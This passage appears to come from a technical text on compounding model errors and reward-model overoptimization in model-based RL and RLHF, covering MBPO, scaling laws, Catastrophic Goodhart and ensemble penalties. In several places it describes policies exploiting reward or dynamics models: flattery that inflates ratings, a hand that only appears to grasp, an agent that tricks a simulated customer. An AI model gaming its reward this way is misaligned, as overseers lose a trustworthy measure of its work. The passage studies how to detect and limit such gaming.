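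A fixed tolerance of 1 point becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the highest possible return grows too. If a team instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return, a reward model that is off by at most 0.1 per step is safe at any horizon, because its error as a share of that return doesn't grow with the length of the task. A dynamics model with an error of 0.01 is safe only up to 12 steps, and one with an error of 0.0001 up to about 1,100.

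### One answer, one score

Neither kind of growth occurs in single-answer RLHF. If we treat each token (a word or part of a word) that the language model writes as an action and the text so far as the state, the next state is the same text with the new token added. Predicting it requires no learned model, so the dynamics error is zero. The reward model scores the answer once, when it is complete. If that score is 0.3 too high, the estimated value of the answer is too, whether the answer has 10 tokens or 10,000.

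The result is the same if we treat the whole answer as one action, as in a contextual bandit, because no later state counts toward the return.

An early mistake in a long answer, such as a wrong second line in a proof, may still ruin everything after it, but the policy makes that mistake, and the reward model scores the actual text. A reward model may also score long answers less accurately than short ones, which makes its single error larger but does not make it compound.

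### Agents that act over many turns

A language model acting as an agent writes something, receives a response and writes again. The response might be a customer's reply, a web page or a program's output. The agent's own text doesn't determine the response, so something else has to supply it during training.

| Training setup | Source of the next state | How model errors grow |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, scored once | The text itself | They don't |
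| Many turns with real tools, scored at the end | The real tools | One reward error, as with a single answer |
| Many turns with real tools, scored every turn | The real tools | Reward errors add up |
| Many turns with a simulated user or tool | A learned model | Errors also carry into later turns |

In the last row, the simulated user is a dynamics model, even if the team thinks of it as part of the data pipeline. Suppose that in 1% of turns it gives a reply no real customer would give. About 10% of 10-turn conversations and 39% of 50-turn conversations will contain at least one such reply. After that reply, the agent is practicing for a conversation that wouldn't have happened. If the agent can provoke these replies, for example by finding a phrase that makes the simulated customer accept any offer, training will reward it for doing so.

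Scoring a long task only once, at the end, avoids adding up errors from every turn, but the final score may be harder to get right. A reward model that reads a 200-step record of an agent's work has more to check than one that reads a single answer.

### Whether dynamics models deserve their reputation

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory doesn't support the common belief that dynamics models are especially prone to compounding errors. He states the simulation lemma as

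$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{average one-step error}),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment. Jiang calls this linear in the horizon, because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. He points out that almost all methods that learn from single transitions do no better. These include *model-free* methods, which learn the value of actions directly without predicting the next state. When the aim is to find a good policy, several popular model-free methods have an error that grows with the square of the horizon.

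This is compatible with the safe-horizon theorem. $V_{\max}$ is itself the highest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the limit, measured in return, still grows with the square of the horizon. Jiang's argument is a good reason not to abandon dynamics models for model-free learning, but dynamics error still behaves differently from reward error, whose effect grows only linearly with the horizon.

Jiang blames the poor reputation on how engineers train the models. The lemma requires a small error in the predicted probabilities. Many teams instead train a model to make one definite prediction and penalize its distance from what happened. Suppose a ball bounces one meter left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is that the ball doesn't move. This prediction puts all the probability on an outcome that never happens, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe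 horizon for a tolerance of 1 point is only 2 steps.

Jiang adds that penalizing distance is reasonable if nearby states have similar values, which is the idea behind the Lipschitz bound. This penalty suits a thermostat better than a robot gripper, because a room 0.1°F too warm is almost as good as one at the target temperature, but a gripper that closes a centimeter too early may miss the object.

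Jiang's more favorable account also depends on the training data. If some situations are up to 20 times as common under the policy as in the recordings, an average error of 0.001 in the recordings could become 0.02 for the policy. Jiang mostly considers how well a model evaluates a policy chosen in advance, but a policy optimized against the model is more likely to reach situations that the recordings rarely cover.

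### Long rollouts that work in practice

Policies trained on long imagined rollouts can do well in the real environment, as Ha and Schmidhuber's best Doom agent did. In the WoVR robot experiments, training policies entirely on generated video raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0% on one real robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one.

Errors in generated video also seem to grow more slowly than the worst case would allow. WoVR compared generated and recorded videos using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The score was 0.047 for sequences of 128 frames and 0.091 for 512 frames, so making the video four times as long roughly doubled the difference. For three other video models, the score rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. WoVR's result may be partly because its model can always refer to the real first frame. In a separate comparison on 512-frame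 sequences, removing that frame raised the score from 0.091 to 0.133. Visual accuracy isn't enough for training, though, because an almost perfect video can still show a false success.

Longer tasks were still harder. On the long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. It reached between 77% and 84% on the benchmark's three other groups of tasks, though the original policy had also done better on those. An earlier system that trained on generated video improved on those three groups but not on the long tasks. WoVR starts some rollouts just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the model has fewer steps to predict. Without this feature, average success on two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

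These results are consistent with the bounds, which limit the worst case. They show that a long horizon alone doesn't make a dynamics model useless. Whether errors fade or grow depends on the task, and engineers can find out by comparing imagined and real runs of increasing length.

### Rewards for states that never occur

The Lipschitz bound has separate terms for reward error and dynamics error, which suggests a team can work on each separately. This becomes difficult when the reward model has to score states that only the dynamics model produces.

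*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit in the center adds 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch around it. In one experiment, the patch is too small to contain all the information the model needs, so the model gets some pixels of the explosions wrong.

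A reward function that detects the game's real explosions is perfectly accurate on every image the game can produce, but it doesn't detect the malformed explosions in imagined rollouts. Hits in those rollouts therefore get no reward, while each shot still loses a point. Planning with this reward function failed. No amount of data from the real game could have fixed this, because the malformed images never occur there and have no true reward. A few wrong pixels change the reward from 20 to 0, so $L_r$ is enormous and the Lipschitz bound guarantees little.

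To fix this, Talvitie runs the same actions in the game and in the dynamics model side by side, and trains the reward model to give each imagined image the reward that the real game gave at that step. The reward model learns to treat a malformed explosion as a hit. With this training, planning worked about as well as with a perfect model. Talvitie proves that when the game is deterministic and the actions in the rollouts don't depend on the state, matching rewards in this way limits the error in the predicted return, even if the imagined images are wrong.

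The remedy can fail when the environment is random, as an example from Jiang's note shows. A first move leads to room A or room C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 point in A and nothing in C, and going right does the reverse. If the real run enters A and the imagined one enters C, the real reward is paired with the wrong room. Over many runs, the reward model would come to predict half a point for either direction in either room, although a policy that chooses its direction based on the room can always earn 1.

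In Talvitie's game, the combined errors made good actions look worthless. In robot training, they can make failures look like successes, because even an accurate reward model will reward a grasp that succeeds only in the generated video. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward when the video looks unreliable. They train a third model to estimate how far each short piece of generated video departs from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this estimate is $u$ and the original reward is $R$, the policy receives

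$$\hat R=(1-\alpha u)R.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a success in a video with an estimate of 0.5 earns 85% of the normal reward.

The researchers checked the third model on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had marked as unrealistic. Given one unrealistic and one realistic clip, the model gave the unrealistic one the higher estimate 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so sharp images did not indicate correct predictions.

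The effect on the policies was less clear. Adding the penalty to the same training raised success in simulation from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. A stronger penalty raised the third figure to 66.2%, so the right strength varied by task. On a real robot, the original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, a version of WoVR in 29 and the new method in 32, differences that chance could easily produce. Chen and colleagues also note that they tested mainly on fairly short tasks, where errors have less time to accumulate.

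Limits on how far ahead a policy can safely plan in a dynamics model don't apply to single-answer RLHF, which has no learned dynamics and only one score, but they do apply to language-model agents trained over many turns with a simulated user or tool. If the tools are real and a reward model scores every turn, the reward model's errors add up but don't put the agent in a wrong state. A reward model that is accurate on real outcomes can be trusted on imagined ones only if engineers have also checked it on the states their dynamics model produces.

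## Deciding how far to optimize

The longer a policy trains against an imperfect model, the more chances it has to find the model's errors, so one safeguard is to limit optimization. Teams that use dynamics models shorten the imagined rollouts, keep the policy near the recorded data, and stop when real trials stop improving. Teams that use reward models limit the KL divergence from the starting policy or end training early. Limits on rollout length and KL divergence can't simply replace each other, because the first controls how long the model predicts without correction and the second controls how far the policy moves.

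### Short rollouts from real states

The best-known limit on rollout length comes from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Its method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), records the real states that the policy has visited. It repeatedly picks one of these states, runs the current policy in the dynamics model for $k$ steps from there, and trains the policy on the result. A 1,000-step task then never requires a 1,000-step prediction, and the policy still trains on the late stages because some of the recorded states come from them.

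The choice of $k$ balances two errors. With short rollouts, the policy trains mostly on states that an older policy reached, which may be out of date. With long ones, the model's errors build up. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the old and current policies, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error, measured in the same way, on the states the current policy visits. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ and $h$ is the effective horizon, one of the bounds that Janner and colleagues prove simplifies to

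$$\text{real return}\;\ge\;\text{estimated return}-2r_{\max}h\,\big(h\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi+k\,\varepsilon_m\big).$$

A single-step rollout improves this bound over no rollout only if the model's error, $\varepsilon_m$, is smaller than the change in the policy, $\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best rollout length is 11 steps if $\varepsilon_m$ is 90% of $\varepsilon_\pi$, and 69 steps if it is 50%.

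An earlier version of the bound assumed that changing the policy by $\varepsilon_\pi$ could add $2\varepsilon_\pi$ to the model's error. Under this assumption, the condition never holds, and the best choice is not to use the model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error changes by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose with the KL divergence between the policies, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

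In experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at one step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and the model was too inaccurate for 500-step rollouts to be useful. There was little sign of exploitation. The Hopper policy's return in the model closely tracked its real return, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

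### What later tests found

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested MBPO with one-step rollouts on a wider range of tasks. On six OpenAI Gym tasks, the kind used in the original experiments, MBPO learned faster than soft actor-critic, the model-free method it builds on. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine, it usually did worse than soft actor-critic, and in six of 15 tasks it never improved on a random policy. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator let the policy learn, but still didn't give MBPO a consistent advantage.

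These failures came from how the model's prediction targets were set up, not from exploitation. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that MBPO's model predicted the next state and the reward together, and that the difference in their numerical scales kept it from learning the reward. Predicted rewards stayed near zero, so the policy had little reward signal to learn from. The model also predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions more uncertain on these tasks. With both problems fixed, MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks the follow-up counts as failures. A policy's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its rollouts were too long.

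Rollouts can also be too short. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained policies on fixed recordings, using rollouts that routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Their method ends a rollout when the models in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. Lower thresholds produced shorter rollouts and worse policies. The average score on 12 sets of recordings from walking and running robots fell from 80.1 with the highest threshold to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5 with the lowest.

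The short rollouts failed because the training method has to estimate all the reward still to come when a rollout ends, and it tends to overestimate this for actions the recordings don't cover. With $\gamma=0.99$, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout but only 0.6% after a 512-step one. MBPO can correct these overestimates by collecting new data, but a team with fixed recordings can't. However, Ni and colleagues chose some settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a team without access to it couldn't do.

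*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also reports better robot policies with longer rollouts, within the range it tested, possibly because only success earned reward and longer rollouts are more likely to reach it. The best length therefore depends on the model and the task. Some methods adjust it as they run, such as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which modifies MBPO to adapt rollout length based on where the model seems reliable.

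None of this helps with single-answer RLHF, which has no imagined rollout to shorten.

### Measuring overoptimization of a reward model

The main evidence on how far to optimize a reward model comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

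They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n needs no further training, and its KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

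where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon the gains run out.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain is 1.25 points at the peak and falls back to zero at 25 nats. A better reward model with $\beta=0.1$ would move the peak to 25 nats and double the maximum gain.

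Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

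Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, only $\beta$ had to change, and one value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. The penalty slowed the policy's divergence from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence it raised the proxy score and left the gold score about the same. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

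They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to pass it. A policy can increase its KL divergence through changes that don't affect quality, such as swapping one phrase for another, while a small but well-aimed change can have a large effect. A safe KL limit for best-of-n therefore can't be reused for reinforcement learning.

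With robot policies, engineers often measure KL divergence between the actions chosen at each step, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. A car that steers slightly farther left at every step soon leaves the road. This problem doesn't arise in single-answer RLHF, because the KL divergence covers the whole answer.

### Matching the budget to the data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results but couldn't find a simple formula for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the team has $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the average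 gain over a starting policy that chooses without regard to reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two limits have separate proofs. Raising the average of a normally distributed reward by $\Delta$ requires at least $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of KL divergence, so $K$ nats allow a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, about $2pM$ of which are relevant to the prompt. The data gives no information about any other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in expectation.

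Once $K$ reaches $\ln(1+2pM)$, a larger budget no longer raises the limit:

| Comparisons | Share of answers relevant to a prompt | Budget at which the limit levels off | Highest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 300,000 | 100% | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ |
| 3,000 | 1% | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 1% | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

If every answer is relevant, 100 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 24%. Doubling the comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra budget.

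To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with up to $n = 8{,}192$ answers each. For each $M$, they recorded the highest gold score at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

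The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. Both curves show the main finding, that returns diminish quickly. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a method that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but they didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels. They also fitted the height and slope of each curve to the data, so the experiment doesn't show how close real systems come to the ceilings in the table.

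The leveling-off point isn't a safe budget for optimization. The formula limits what any method could gain from the data, but optimizing a particular reward model may start to lower true reward much earlier. The proof that the law is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. This proxy is right on average for every policy that relies only on those comparisons, so optimizing it further never lowers expected true reward. Real reward models lack this guarantee, and gold scores fell in the earlier experiments.

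### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

The $\sqrt{2K}$ limit applies to true reward. A reward model's score can rise much faster if its errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its true quality stays about the same.

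Suppose the chance that the starting policy writes an answer scored more than $t$ points too high is $1/t^3$. Answers overrated by 1,000 points then have a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that writes them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers overrated by a million points 0.1% of the time, it gains about 1,000 points with a divergence of only 0.03 nats. The quality of its other answers doesn't change. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, even a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

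The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

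The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two small models from 2024. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and they inferred that the errors were probably light-tailed from the tails of the scores.

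Light tails rule out this failure, but ordinary overoptimization can still happen. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. In the simplest case, where quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement. Gao and colleagues instead saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality weren't independent in those experiments. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers will overrate answers that padding has made worse.

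### Bounded and unbounded errors

A dynamics model can be safer in this respect if the true reward is known. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and 0 otherwise. However wrong the dynamics model is, no imagined run can return more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. A policy that does well in the model may still make the real robot fall over at once.

A small KL budget then gives some protection. If returns lie between 0 and $h$, moving the policy by $K$ nats, measured over whole imagined runs, can change its average predicted return by at most $h\sqrt{K/2}$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probabilities can differ at a given KL divergence. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the change is at most 10% of the range. A policy can't exceed this limit by finding a few extremely high-scoring runs, because no run can return more than $h$.

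The protection depends on using the known reward. Rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, but MBPO learns its own reward model and a separate network that estimates future return. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report that this network sometimes gave estimates around −100 million, although true returns in the suite cannot be negative. Engineers can prevent such estimates by restricting the network's output to the possible range.

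A known reward has no such ceiling if it grows with a quantity the model predicts, such as speed. If a simulated robot's reward at each step equals its speed and the model predicts a million meters per second, the correct formula gives a reward of a million. In one of Ni and colleagues' models of a running cheetah, the predicted states started to explode after about 10 steps, and the errors in predicted reward grew with them. The reward was learned in this case, but a correct formula for speed would also have produced enormous rewards from those states. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals at each step, limited how far each prediction could move and kept the states from exploding.

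A learned reward can have a ceiling too, since engineers can clip its scores to a fixed range.

| Source of the reward | Largest possible imaginary gain |
|---|---|
| Known reward between 0 and 1, learned dynamics | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Known reward equal to speed, learned dynamics | No limit unless predicted speed has one |
| Learned score for one answer, not clipped | No general limit |
| Learned score for one answer, clipped to between 0 and 1 | 1 |

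Clipping prevents the catastrophic case but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose task involves large profits and losses. Clipped rewards would give it the same penalty for losing a thousand dollars as for losing a million. Clipping suits a chatbot better if no answer is worth a thousand times as much as a good one. Even then, a policy can get the maximum score for bad answers that the reward model overrates.

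### Stopping when real trials stop improving

Neither rollout length nor KL divergence has a safe value known in advance, so teams need a way to tell when training has gone too far. With a dynamics model, they can save the policy at intervals, test each version in the real environment and keep the best. A few real runs would have revealed the problem in Ariq and Ahmad's experiments with a simulated cheetah, where further training cut one policy's real return by more than half while its predicted return barely changed.

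The policy that scores best in testing will usually have a score above its true success rate. Suppose ten saved policies all succeed 50% of the time. If a team tests each one 30 times, the best score will be about 64% on average, by chance. The team should therefore test the chosen policy again and estimate its success rate from the new trials alone.

Gao and colleagues could find the peak in the same way because they had the gold score. A team training a chatbot usually has to ask people, and collecting more judgments doesn't remove a bias the judges share. Suppose each point of flattery adds half a point to people's ratings. In the first half of training, true quality rises from 50 to 60 and flattery from 0 to 10, so ratings rise from 50 to 65. In the second half, quality falls back to 50 while flattery rises to 60, so ratings rise to 80. A team that trains until ratings stop improving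 will miss the best policy, which came at the halfway point.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out such gaps between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The engineers could have judged when to stop from a sensor that recorded whether the ball had been lifted, but not from the hand's approval rating.

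The A/B test of the GPT-4o update also measured approval, so it gave OpenAI no reason to stop. A more useful trial would measure something that immediate approval can't establish, such as whether the code runs or whether users still think the advice was good a month later. Users would still be judging the advice in the second case, but with more information.

In both settings, more data usually lets a policy move farther from that data, but a team has to find its own limit by testing the same training method on a similar task. Shortening rollouts can help an agent that trains with a simulated user, but not single-answer RLHF. A known, bounded reward rules out unlimited imaginary gains from a dynamics model, and clipping a learned reward does the same if the task has no extreme outcomes that matter. Stopping when real trials stop improving works for a reward model only if the trials measure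 the actual goal rather than the approval the policy has learned to win.

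## Penalizing disagreement among several models

A KL limit or a cap on rollout length restricts the policy everywhere, even where the model is accurate. Engineers can instead restrict it only where the model seems unreliable. To find those places, they train several models for the same task, each with different random initial parameters and the data in a different order. The models usually make similar predictions where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so wide disagreement suggests that the predictions are unreliable.

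Suppose three dynamics models predict returns of 2, 5 and 9 for a route through a region that the recordings don't cover. The average is 5.3, so a policy trained on the average would prefer this route to a familiar one that all three models value at 4. The standard deviation of the three predictions is about 2.9. Subtracting it from the average lowers the new route's value to 2.5, so the policy chooses the familiar route. The penalty will sometimes make the policy miss a better route, as it would here if the new route were worth 9.

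### Subtracting a penalty or ending the run

Two methods from 2020 established this kind of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, which relies on fixed recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained the policy on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the dynamics model may be and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove a guarantee for the case where $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error. If $\lambda$ is large enough, no policy's penalized return exceeds its real return. The penalized return also falls short of the real one by at most $2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$, where $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the total discounted $u$ that the policy meets in the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return therefore satisfies

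$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)\big].$$

It does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where $u$ is small.

The proof requires a severe penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99 if $u$ measures the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. A 1% error then cancels almost all of the reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and used an estimate of $u$ that has no guarantee. Each of their networks predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and $u$ is the largest spread that any network predicts. This isn't strictly disagreement between networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement as the typical choice in such methods.

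Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the unpenalized method it builds on. The penalty still let policies outperform the recorded behavior. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the policy had to make it jump while running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 points, while MBPO's policy scored 2,971 and MOPO's 4,017.

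Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, ended the imagined run instead of reducing the reward. They trained four dynamics models and measured the largest distance between any two predictions. If $f_i$ is the next state that model $i$ predicts, the rule is

$$\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert>\text{threshold}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s'=\text{HALT},\qquad r(\text{HALT})=-\kappa.$$

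HALT is an *absorbing state*, so the policy can never leave it. The policy also loses $\kappa$ points at every later step. With $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, these discounted losses add up to 100 points. MOReL's policy therefore can't take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, as MOPO's can.

MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings, while the next best method had the best score in 5. On the 12 sets of recordings used for MOPO, MOReL's average score was 64.4. Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without the HALT state. These policies often did as well as earlier methods at first, but their real returns could collapse after a few hundred updates, a sign of exploitation. With the HALT state, the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return.

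Pessimism can't replace missing information, though. On a simulated hopping robot, MOReL's policy scored 3,642 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only 2,354 with recordings from a random one.

### Learned robot simulators since 2025

Both methods are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends the run in unreliable regions, but with a reward of 0 from then on. This discourages the policy from entering them only if continuing would have earned more than 0. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) trains several networks to predict future return and penalizes plans on which they disagree.

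*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from recordings alone, penalizing disagreement among five predictors. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) repeats this kind of training for a four-legged robot and tests the policies in a conventional simulator. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the learned model and the simulator but also lowered the reward in the learned model.

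Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested whether the five predictors' disagreement tracks their error. The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps. But for the model that the developers released, the disagreement was much too small. The truth lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement matched the size of the errors.

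One cause was that the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every predictor as its next input, so their separate errors never build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the figure rose to 33%. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate if disagreement is too small by a constant factor, but in this model the shortfall grew with the length of the rollout, so no single $\lambda$ would suit every step. Singh studied one robot and one gait and trained no policies, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

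Several models can also agree that a robot is about to hit a wall, so low uncertainty doesn't mean that a plan is safe. In a simulated navigation task with 12 obstacles, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found that an ensemble of three models predicted more accurately than a single learned model but led to worse plans. With the ensemble, the robot collided in 38% of runs.

### Five reward models instead of one

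Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied the method to RLHF. Like Gao and colleagues, they labeled pairs of answers with a gold reward model. They then trained five small reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways of combining the five scores $R_i$:

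$$\text{mean}_i\,R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \text{mean}_i\,R_i-\lambda\,\text{var}_i\,R_i.$$

With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither using the ensemble's minimum score nor penalizing variance led to overoptimization, but using the mean score did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

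In reinforcement learning, using the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

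This experiment favored ensembles because its labeling errors were random. Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by favoring long answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained most of their reward models on human preferences. They also made their ensembles more varied by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

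The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The table shows how often best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting policy's summaries.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
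| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated these comparisons with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data. Ensembles still helped when evaluated with PaLM 2, but this evaluation showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the one with the larger reward model.

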